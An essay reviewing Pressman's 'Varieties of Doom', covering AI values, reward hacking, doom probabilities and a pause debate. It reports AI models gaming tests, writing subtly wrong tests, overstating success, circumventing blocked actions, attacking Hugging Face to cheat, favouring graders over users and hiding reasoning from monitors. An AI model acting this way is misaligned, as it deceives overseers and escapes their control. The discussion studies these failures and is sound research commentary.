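Pressman makes a better criticism in the same passage. If an outcome can be an entire history, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent has one does very little to predict what it will do. Pressman compares describing an agent this way to explaining a program's behaviour through assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. They would rather ask what produces the agent's preferences. This doesn't remove the danger, however. Pressman says that long-term planning produces the drives to avoid shutdown and protect one's goals,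 and an AI could plan far ahead whatever theory describes its preferences.

According to Pressman, people start with a few reflexes and rewards, such as cringing and the pleasure of warmth. They learn what leads to the rewards, and the things they learn to seek become rewarding too. Some innate rewards may attach to concepts instead of sensations, which would require different brains to form those concepts in similar ways. Pressman compares this account to that of the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes.

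Pressman thinks that sex and bonding with a newborn are innate, but that people may have learned the general wish to reproduce because children were once useful to their parents. This would help explain why birth rates fall when children become an economic burden. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) similarly proposes that culture and personal history shape a person's concepts, while a reward system marks some of them as good or bad.

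If this is right, engineers need to find the starting rewards rather than write out every human value. Pressman would look for those rewards in near-universal features of human cultures and in video games, which people play for hours without expecting money, mates or status.

Boredom is Pressman's main example of a value that AI may acquire more easily. Each time a language model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, so an agent built on one needs some way to break the loop. Pressman interprets boredom as a way to prevent loops over several timescales, or as a push to explore when learning slows down.

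A reader replied that an AI could be self-aware, keep learning, avoid loops and still make paperclips. Another pointed out that an AI might get similar behaviour from a different mechanism, without the by-products of the human one. Both objections are strong, because a program that stops itself from printing one word forever might still replay its best moment forever. Pressman concedes that people wouldn't value some versions of boredom. His argument is a good reason to expect AI agents to have some kind of loop prevention, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have a taste for variety that humans would recognise.

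### Solving reward hacking early

MiniHF's model that spammed "yes" had found an easy way to score well. Pressman expects a very capable planner that simply maximises reward to break into the machine that counts the reward, because that is the easiest way to score well. They think plans for keeping such an AI correctable fail because they depend on the AI not noticing this option.

Pressman's proposed solution is for an agent to learn an aversion like the one most people have to heroin. They are able to plan to get it but don't, because they have learned to fear the reward it offers. The agent would first practice on tasks that a program can verify, where cheating spoils its own plans. It would then write its own reward checks, which are small programs that test the next step, the middle of a plan and the final result. It would get small, steady rewards for routine progress and larger ones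 when a plan clearly works.

Suppose an agent is copying old weather records into a database. It checks one page against a known transcription, tests whether the monthly totals add up, and compares the finished database with another archive. If an error gets past each check one time in ten, and the checks fail independently, it gets past all three one time in a thousand. But the agent wrote all three checks, and if they tend to miss the same errors, the chance could be close to one in ten. *Varieties of Doom* includes no experiment testing how well the method works.

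Pressman is hopeful even if this remedy is wrong, because developers are running into reward hacking early. The best case is that nobody can build a generalist agent without thoroughly solving the problem, and the worst is that it stays hidden until the agent is superintelligent.

A reader asked why developers couldn't just keep patching cheats until the AI was clever enough to hide them. Pressman replied that no patch would stop Anthropic's model Claude from writing subtly wrong software tests, and that checking every test by hand would defeat the purpose of automation. The reader then suggested having separate copies of the model write the code and the tests, planting bugs to see whether the tests catch them, and having a weaker but more trusted model review the results. Companies also divide work between employees and check it, so a useful agent may not need to be honest without supervision.

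The evidence from 2026 favours the reader. Rogero writes for MIRI, which has a stake in the dispute, but takes most of the findings from AI companies and outside evaluators. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. The research group Transluce found agents overstating their success and weakening oversight in real coding sessions, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe.

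People are therefore already using agents whose developers haven't solved reward hacking. Pressman could answer that these agents still need supervision and aren't fully autonomous. That answer would be consistent with the claim about fully autonomous agents, but would also allow the gradual patching that worried the reader.

Pressman's theory that cheating starts as a tic fits one case from 2026. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to text about goblins and gremlins. The trained models mentioned such creatures more often, OpenAI used their outputs to tune new models, and the habit grew. But *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that often reason about how developers evaluate them and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps.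 Pressman's "baby gate" against tics won't stop that kind of cheating.

Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested reward-seeking more directly in July 2026. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader would reward one thing while the users or developers wanted another. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This is a problem for Pressman's remedy, because practice on verifiable tasks might teach an agent to please the verifier. The versions came from a run without safety training, so released models may behave better. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that an agent that always sought reward would be less trustworthy than the same models seem in everyday use.

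Developers might also look for signs of cheating in the network's activity and train against them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that this produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, a short LessWrong post, Pressman says the result depends on how easily the model can disguise the signs without harming its thinking, and on how strongly training favours the bad behaviour.

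A simple detector probably won't work against an AI that avoids shutdown because survival helps its plans. A method that captures the deep structure of the model's thinking might work against an inessential form of cheating early in training, and the model could then learn to evaluate itself honestly. Pressman adds that people who train this way almost certainly can't explain why their detector would keep working. A related technique has already failed. According to Rogero, training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

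## Pressman's odds for AI doom and their case against a pause

In private, Pressman sometimes gave their p(doom), or probability that AI leads to catastrophe, as 12%. They disliked the question because "doom" seemed to lump together several things. People also treated anyone above 10% as a "doomer" who ought to support drastic measures, and Pressman didn't think that followed. Pressman decided not to give a number in public until they could explain what it covered, which they do in *Varieties of Doom*.

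Pressman imagines someone in 1900 who puts the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20%. An opponent asks why this person won't ban machines that emit carbon dioxide, and accuses them of gambling with everyone's lives. Pressman thinks the ban would have been the dangerous choice, even though the opponent would have sounded wise. Pressman is right that the probability of a disaster can't settle whether a policy is worthwhile unless people also consider the policy's downsides. The comparison is weaker as a guide to AI, because people have decades to respond to warming but would have no chance to respond to extinction.

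The philosopher William MacAskill discussed the same gap between a risk estimate and a policy in the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic had argued that racing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to lower it.

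### Seven kinds of doom

Pressman compares doom to an onion with seven layers. They suspect that people slide between the layers to make it look as if they agree more than they do. Someone who stops believing in one outcome also tends to move their anxiety to another, so arguments about AI risk rarely change minds. The layers are:

1. Existential ennui. Machines become better than people at everything, including friendship, and people have to live with feeling inferior and perhaps alone.
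2. Missing the transhumanist future. AI doesn't bring the endless life that many LessWrong readers hoped for, and people grow old as before or live on a basic income that covers only subsistence.
3. Human cannon fodder. Wars kill people faster than shrinking populations replace them, while states put their money into machines.
4. A successor species. AI minds go to war with humanity, win, and carry on without it.
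5. The paperclip maximizer. An AI turns all matter into something worthless.
6. Recipes for ruin. The scientist Michael Nielsen uses this name for undiscovered technologies that could destroy civilisation, and very fast AI research might find one.
7. Large but finite damnation. AI torments people instead of killing them. Yudkowsky dismisses this, but Pressman points to Sydney, the erratic Bing persona, as a sign that AI might be capable of something like spite. They deliberately say little more, because they think spreading such ideas does harm.

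Pressman considers the third outcome the most likely. They base it on what happened to American horses, whose numbers levelled off after Ford's Model T came out, partly because armies bought about 1.3 million American horses and mules for the First World War. This made horses more expensive and cars easier to justify. Pressman expects autonomous weapons to make wars long and deadly while machine labour gets cheaper. They expect that at some point a state will gain more security from another machine than from another citizen, and will stop treating a falling birth rate as an emergency.

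Birth rates are already low enough to make this plausible. Pressman gives 1.62 children per woman for the United States and 0.72 for South Korea. A stable population needs about 2.1, so each South Korean generation would be roughly a third the size of the last. AI didn't cause that decline, but it could remove a government's main reasons for trying to reverse it. The outcome doesn't require superintelligence, so a treaty banning superintelligence wouldn't prevent it.

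Pressman finds some comfort in what later happened to the horses. The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and still had 6.7 million in 2023. The same proportional fall would take the country's human population back to its 1906 level.

People have protections that horses lacked, such as property and votes. Pressman doubts that economically useless humans would keep much property. One reader replied that even the whole Earth would be a tiny share of an advanced AI civilisation's wealth, so taking it wouldn't be worth the slightest disruption. That reasoning might protect people living alongside a rich AI civilisation, but Pressman's scenario begins earlier, with human governments short of money and at war.

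### Would the successors be worth valuing?

Pressman says AI killing everyone would be an atrocity, but thinks what comes afterwards matters a great deal. They use "successor species" to mean AI minds that replace humanity and may or may not have lives worth valuing. Their test for this, taken from Yudkowsky, is whether the minds would be conscious, care about each other and have fun. Pressman divides the test into six traits and gives each a rough probability. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward instead of doing what is supposed to earn it.

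| Trait | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Being conscious | 80% | Language models show self-awareness, though an AI built mostly around search would be less likely to be conscious |
| Having other minds to care about | 90% | Interstellar distances would separate even copies of one AI |
| Caring about each other | 99%, if they want fun | They would cooperate to have fun together |
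| Getting bored | 90% | Agents need a way to break out of loops |
| Avoiding wireheading | 80% | Developers will probably have to solve reward hacking before general agents work |
| Continuing to learn | 90% | Successful agents already work through a changing series of learning tasks |

Multiplying the six gives the chance that successors have all of them:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

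Pressman lowers this to one third because the list leaves out other things people might want. They also gave a 50% chance that successors would have a subjective experience of will, but left it out of the calculation. Including it would give 0.23. Yudkowsky's list of what makes a future worthwhile includes choosing freely. Pressman replies that physics already determines people's choices, and that avoiding oppression matters more than feeling like the ultimate author of one's decisions.

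Pressman then multiplies the chances that each trait is missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

They give this as the probability of a paperclip maximizer. They had told people it was below 1%, so the result seemed a little extreme even to them. They advise taking the figures seriously but not literally.

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of the traits, which is only valid if the traits are independent or if each probability already takes the others into account. Several traits could easily depend on one design choice. For example, an AI that relies heavily on search might be less likely to be conscious and also less likely to get bored. If the six figures are right individually, the chance that an AI has all six traits could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.80.

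The second calculation also contains a mistake. As one reader pointed out, the 99% chance of caring applies only if other minds exist and the AI wants fun. An AI with no others to care about is certain not to care, so the 0.01 should be 1. This raises the result a hundredfold, to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the missing traits also tend to go together, the result could be as high as 0.1.

Even a correct calculation would only give the chance of an AI with none of the six traits, which would be much stranger than a paperclip maximizer. As another reader noted, a paperclip maximizer could have several of them. Pressman's low estimate therefore has to rest on their technical reasons for expecting human-like goals.

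If one missing trait makes a future nearly worthless, as the fragility of value thesis holds, the relevant figure becomes the chance that at least one is missing, which is 1 − 0.46, or about 0.54. The reader who calculated this doesn't fully accept the thesis. Another reader thinks that values do work roughly this way, and imagined successors whose lives are rich, varied and meaningful but constantly miserable. Pressman suggests that a human-like successor's future might be worth 70% of a human one, which this reader thought was at least ten times too high.

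### The two buttons

Pressman uses the 70% figure in a choice between two buttons. One represents a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills perhaps 95% of people. The survivors can't reindustrialise because they lack easily reached fossil fuels, and humanity eventually dies out on Earth. The other represents building AI, with a 10% chance of a successor species that kills everyone and then colonises the universe.

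Most of the value at stake is in the distant future. Pressman takes Bostrom's lower estimate that the reachable universe could support 10³⁴ years of human life. A population of 580 million that lasted a million years on Earth would have 5.8 × 10¹⁴. A permanent collapse would therefore lose almost everything. If a full human future is worth 1 and a collapse is worth 0, the long-run values are:

Pause: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

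AI: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

Pressman presses the AI button, but says they would choose the pause if AI produced a paperclip maximizer. On their own figures, however, AI still scores 0.90 with a worthless successor, against 0.85 for the pause. AI also comes out ahead if only deaths among people alive today count, with an expected toll of 10% of them, against 14.25% for the pause. The choice depends on the two risk figures, and Pressman derives neither. They take the 10% from the threshold that some people use for calling someone a doomer. Anyone who shares MIRI's near-certainty of extinction would use a far higher figure for AI and choose the pause.

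Pressman's 15% chance of permanent collapse looks high. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years, such a war would need a more than even chance of ending industrial civilisation forever to produce that figure. If the chance were only one in ten, the pause would score about 0.97, the same as AI and its valuable successor.

Pressman also assigns no risk of nuclear war to the AI button. A powerful AI might keep the peace, but the risk would remain until someone built it. If Pressman's war risk continued for the first ten years, AI would score 0.92 with a valuable successor and 0.85 with a worthless one. If it continued for all 30 years, AI would score only 0.82 even with a valuable successor, which is lower than the pause. The kind of doom Pressman considers most likely involves wars fought with autonomous weapons, perhaps over Taiwan, so they have reason to think AI could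 make war more likely.

The score of 0.85 also favors the pause, because it assumes that AI will be perfectly safe afterwards. A more realistic test is a five-year pause, which would carry a 2.7% risk of collapse at Pressman's rate. If the extra time halved the risk from AI, the pause would score 0.92 against 0.90 for no pause with a worthless successor, and 0.96 against 0.97 with a valuable one. In this case the choice does depend on the successor's value, as Pressman thought it should.

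Pressman has another reason to hurry. They think industry and firearms made ordinary people valuable to states as workers and soldiers, and that this, more than moral progress, led to democracy and human rights. They expect automation to remove states' incentive to support either. A civilisation that develops AI later, or rebuilds after a nuclear war, might therefore have worse values than ours.

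One reader objected that Athens had a democracy without advanced technology and Canada got one without a war of independence. Another pointed out that about four American companies control the leading AI systems, and didn't trust any of their leaders with the future. The second objection is more serious for Pressman's policy, because if automation makes rulers less dependent on their people, building AI sooner brings that danger closer. Building it sooner helps only if somebody first makes the AI's values good.

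### Dangerous inventions and cyber defence

Pressman's 10% on the AI button covers only the risk of a murderous successor species. They think recipes for ruin are much more plausible than a paperclip maximizer, and AI could make these recipes easier to find. Pressman worries most about biology, because engineered organisms could attack crops or the oceans in places nobody monitors. They worry less about nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons need specialised equipment that governments can track, and past sarin attacks killed 13 and 90 people rather than tens of thousands.

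Pressman doubts that the biological danger is a good argument against AI in particular, because the internet also spread dangerous knowledge. But unlike an AI model, a web page can't answer follow-up questions or work out why somebody's experiment failed.

Pressman considers cyberattacks perhaps the most overrated AI risk. The price of an attack that breaks into an iPhone without the user clicking anything rose from about $2 million in 2020 to $5 million in 2025, which suggests that good attacks are getting harder to find. Many attacks rely on flaws in old code. Pressman expects defenders, who have more computing power than attackers, to find these flaws first and eventually have AI rewrite the code in safer languages. They forecast a painful period of phishing, hacking campaigns and attacks on apps carelessly written with AI, after which most software exploits would disappear.

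However, more computing power helps only the defenders who use it. Once somebody publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and organisations that are slow to install the fix remain open to attack.

Pressman tried the longer-term remedy with verified-tiff, their partial rewrite of the image library libtiff. It is written in the programming language Rust and uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about what Rust code does. Pressman said one can basically ask an AI model to do the job, and it will prove a decent-sized part of whatever C library it is rewriting. Pressman ran out of tokens before finishing. The project is good evidence that one programmer can now attempt work that used to require rare expertise. But a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and an organisation still has to replace its old library with the new one.

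### The review of MIRI's book

Pressman's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is kinder than its opening suggests. Pressman shortens the title to "Everyone Builds It" because they resent what they see as Soares's ploy to make them repeat the book's thesis. Raymond Arnold defends the title in *The title is reasonable*, a general reply to the book's critics. Arnold thinks the title is probably true and doubts that many people who complain about it really disagree with the book's central claim.

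Pressman disagrees with that claim but chose to focus on the common ground. They think AI research is in an "alignment winter", in which many people wrongly believe alignment is solved. They blame some of MIRI's rhetoric for this belief, so they expected to hate the book, but found that it dropped most of that rhetoric. They emphatically agreed that AI companies aren't serious about alignment, and recommended Yudkowsky's earlier writing to readers who might be able to help. They disliked the book's parables, arguing that a truly urgent warning "does not begin with Once Upon a Time".

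The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had praised the book highly, replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He defended the book's parables as a way to reach people who know nothing about the subject. He thought Pressman greatly overstated how much of alignment was solved and made the case in a "hostile and esoteric manner". But he said there was something important in Pressman's case, and that related arguments had led him to think alignment is less difficult than the book does. He added that the outlook was grim even if Pressman was completely right.

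Pressman was puzzled, because they thought the review was a lot nicer than most people, including Pressman, had expected. They admitted they mostly hadn't written their case down, because they didn't like to state an intuition before they could defend it rigorously. Zvi said he had largely given up trying to decipher their statements, and suspected that much of the argument was still in Pressman's head. This criticism is fair. *Varieties of Doom* fills in much of what was missing, but still doesn't show how it derived its most important numbers.

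In the same discussion, Pressman estimated that having a usable representation of human values was closer to 50% than 5% of the progress needed on alignment. They argued that impossible problems allow no progress at all, so people who insist that there has been "zero progress" discourage the work that might solve the rest. Pressman is right to reject zero, but the 50% has no clear meaning. Progress on one part of a problem can leave another part just as hard, and nobody knows how much work remains on getting an AI to pursue the values it can represent.

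Pressman also objected to plans that postpone the problem. A reader had proposed uploading human minds to computers and running them faster, which would provide something intelligent and aligned with at least some humans. Pressman replied that such a plan yields no partial solutions, and said the same, to a lesser extent, of the campaign group PauseAI. Pressman also argued that people don't extend their values reliably to new situations, and often dislike something until they get used to it. The reader answered that people learn as new situations arise, and an upload would too. The point about partial solutions is a limited objection to a pause, because researchers could keep studying existing models while companies stopped building larger ones.

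### How readers received "Varieties of Doom"

LessWrong readers generally admired the essay more than they agreed with it. One disagreed with most of it but "would love to read more like it". Another rejected many of its premises and inferences but considered it a cogent account of a fairly popular view. A third found it far more sensible than the average LessWrong post but wrong in many places because Pressman didn't distinguish carefully enough between what all advanced civilisations or minds would share and what depends on their particular histories.

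The essay's claim near the end that humanism is dead affected readers most. One felt haunted by it but blamed the internet and hoped people could revive humanism, and another got chills from the closing pages. The essay's length and density put some readers off. One who had tried several times to finish it asked Pressman for more line breaks.
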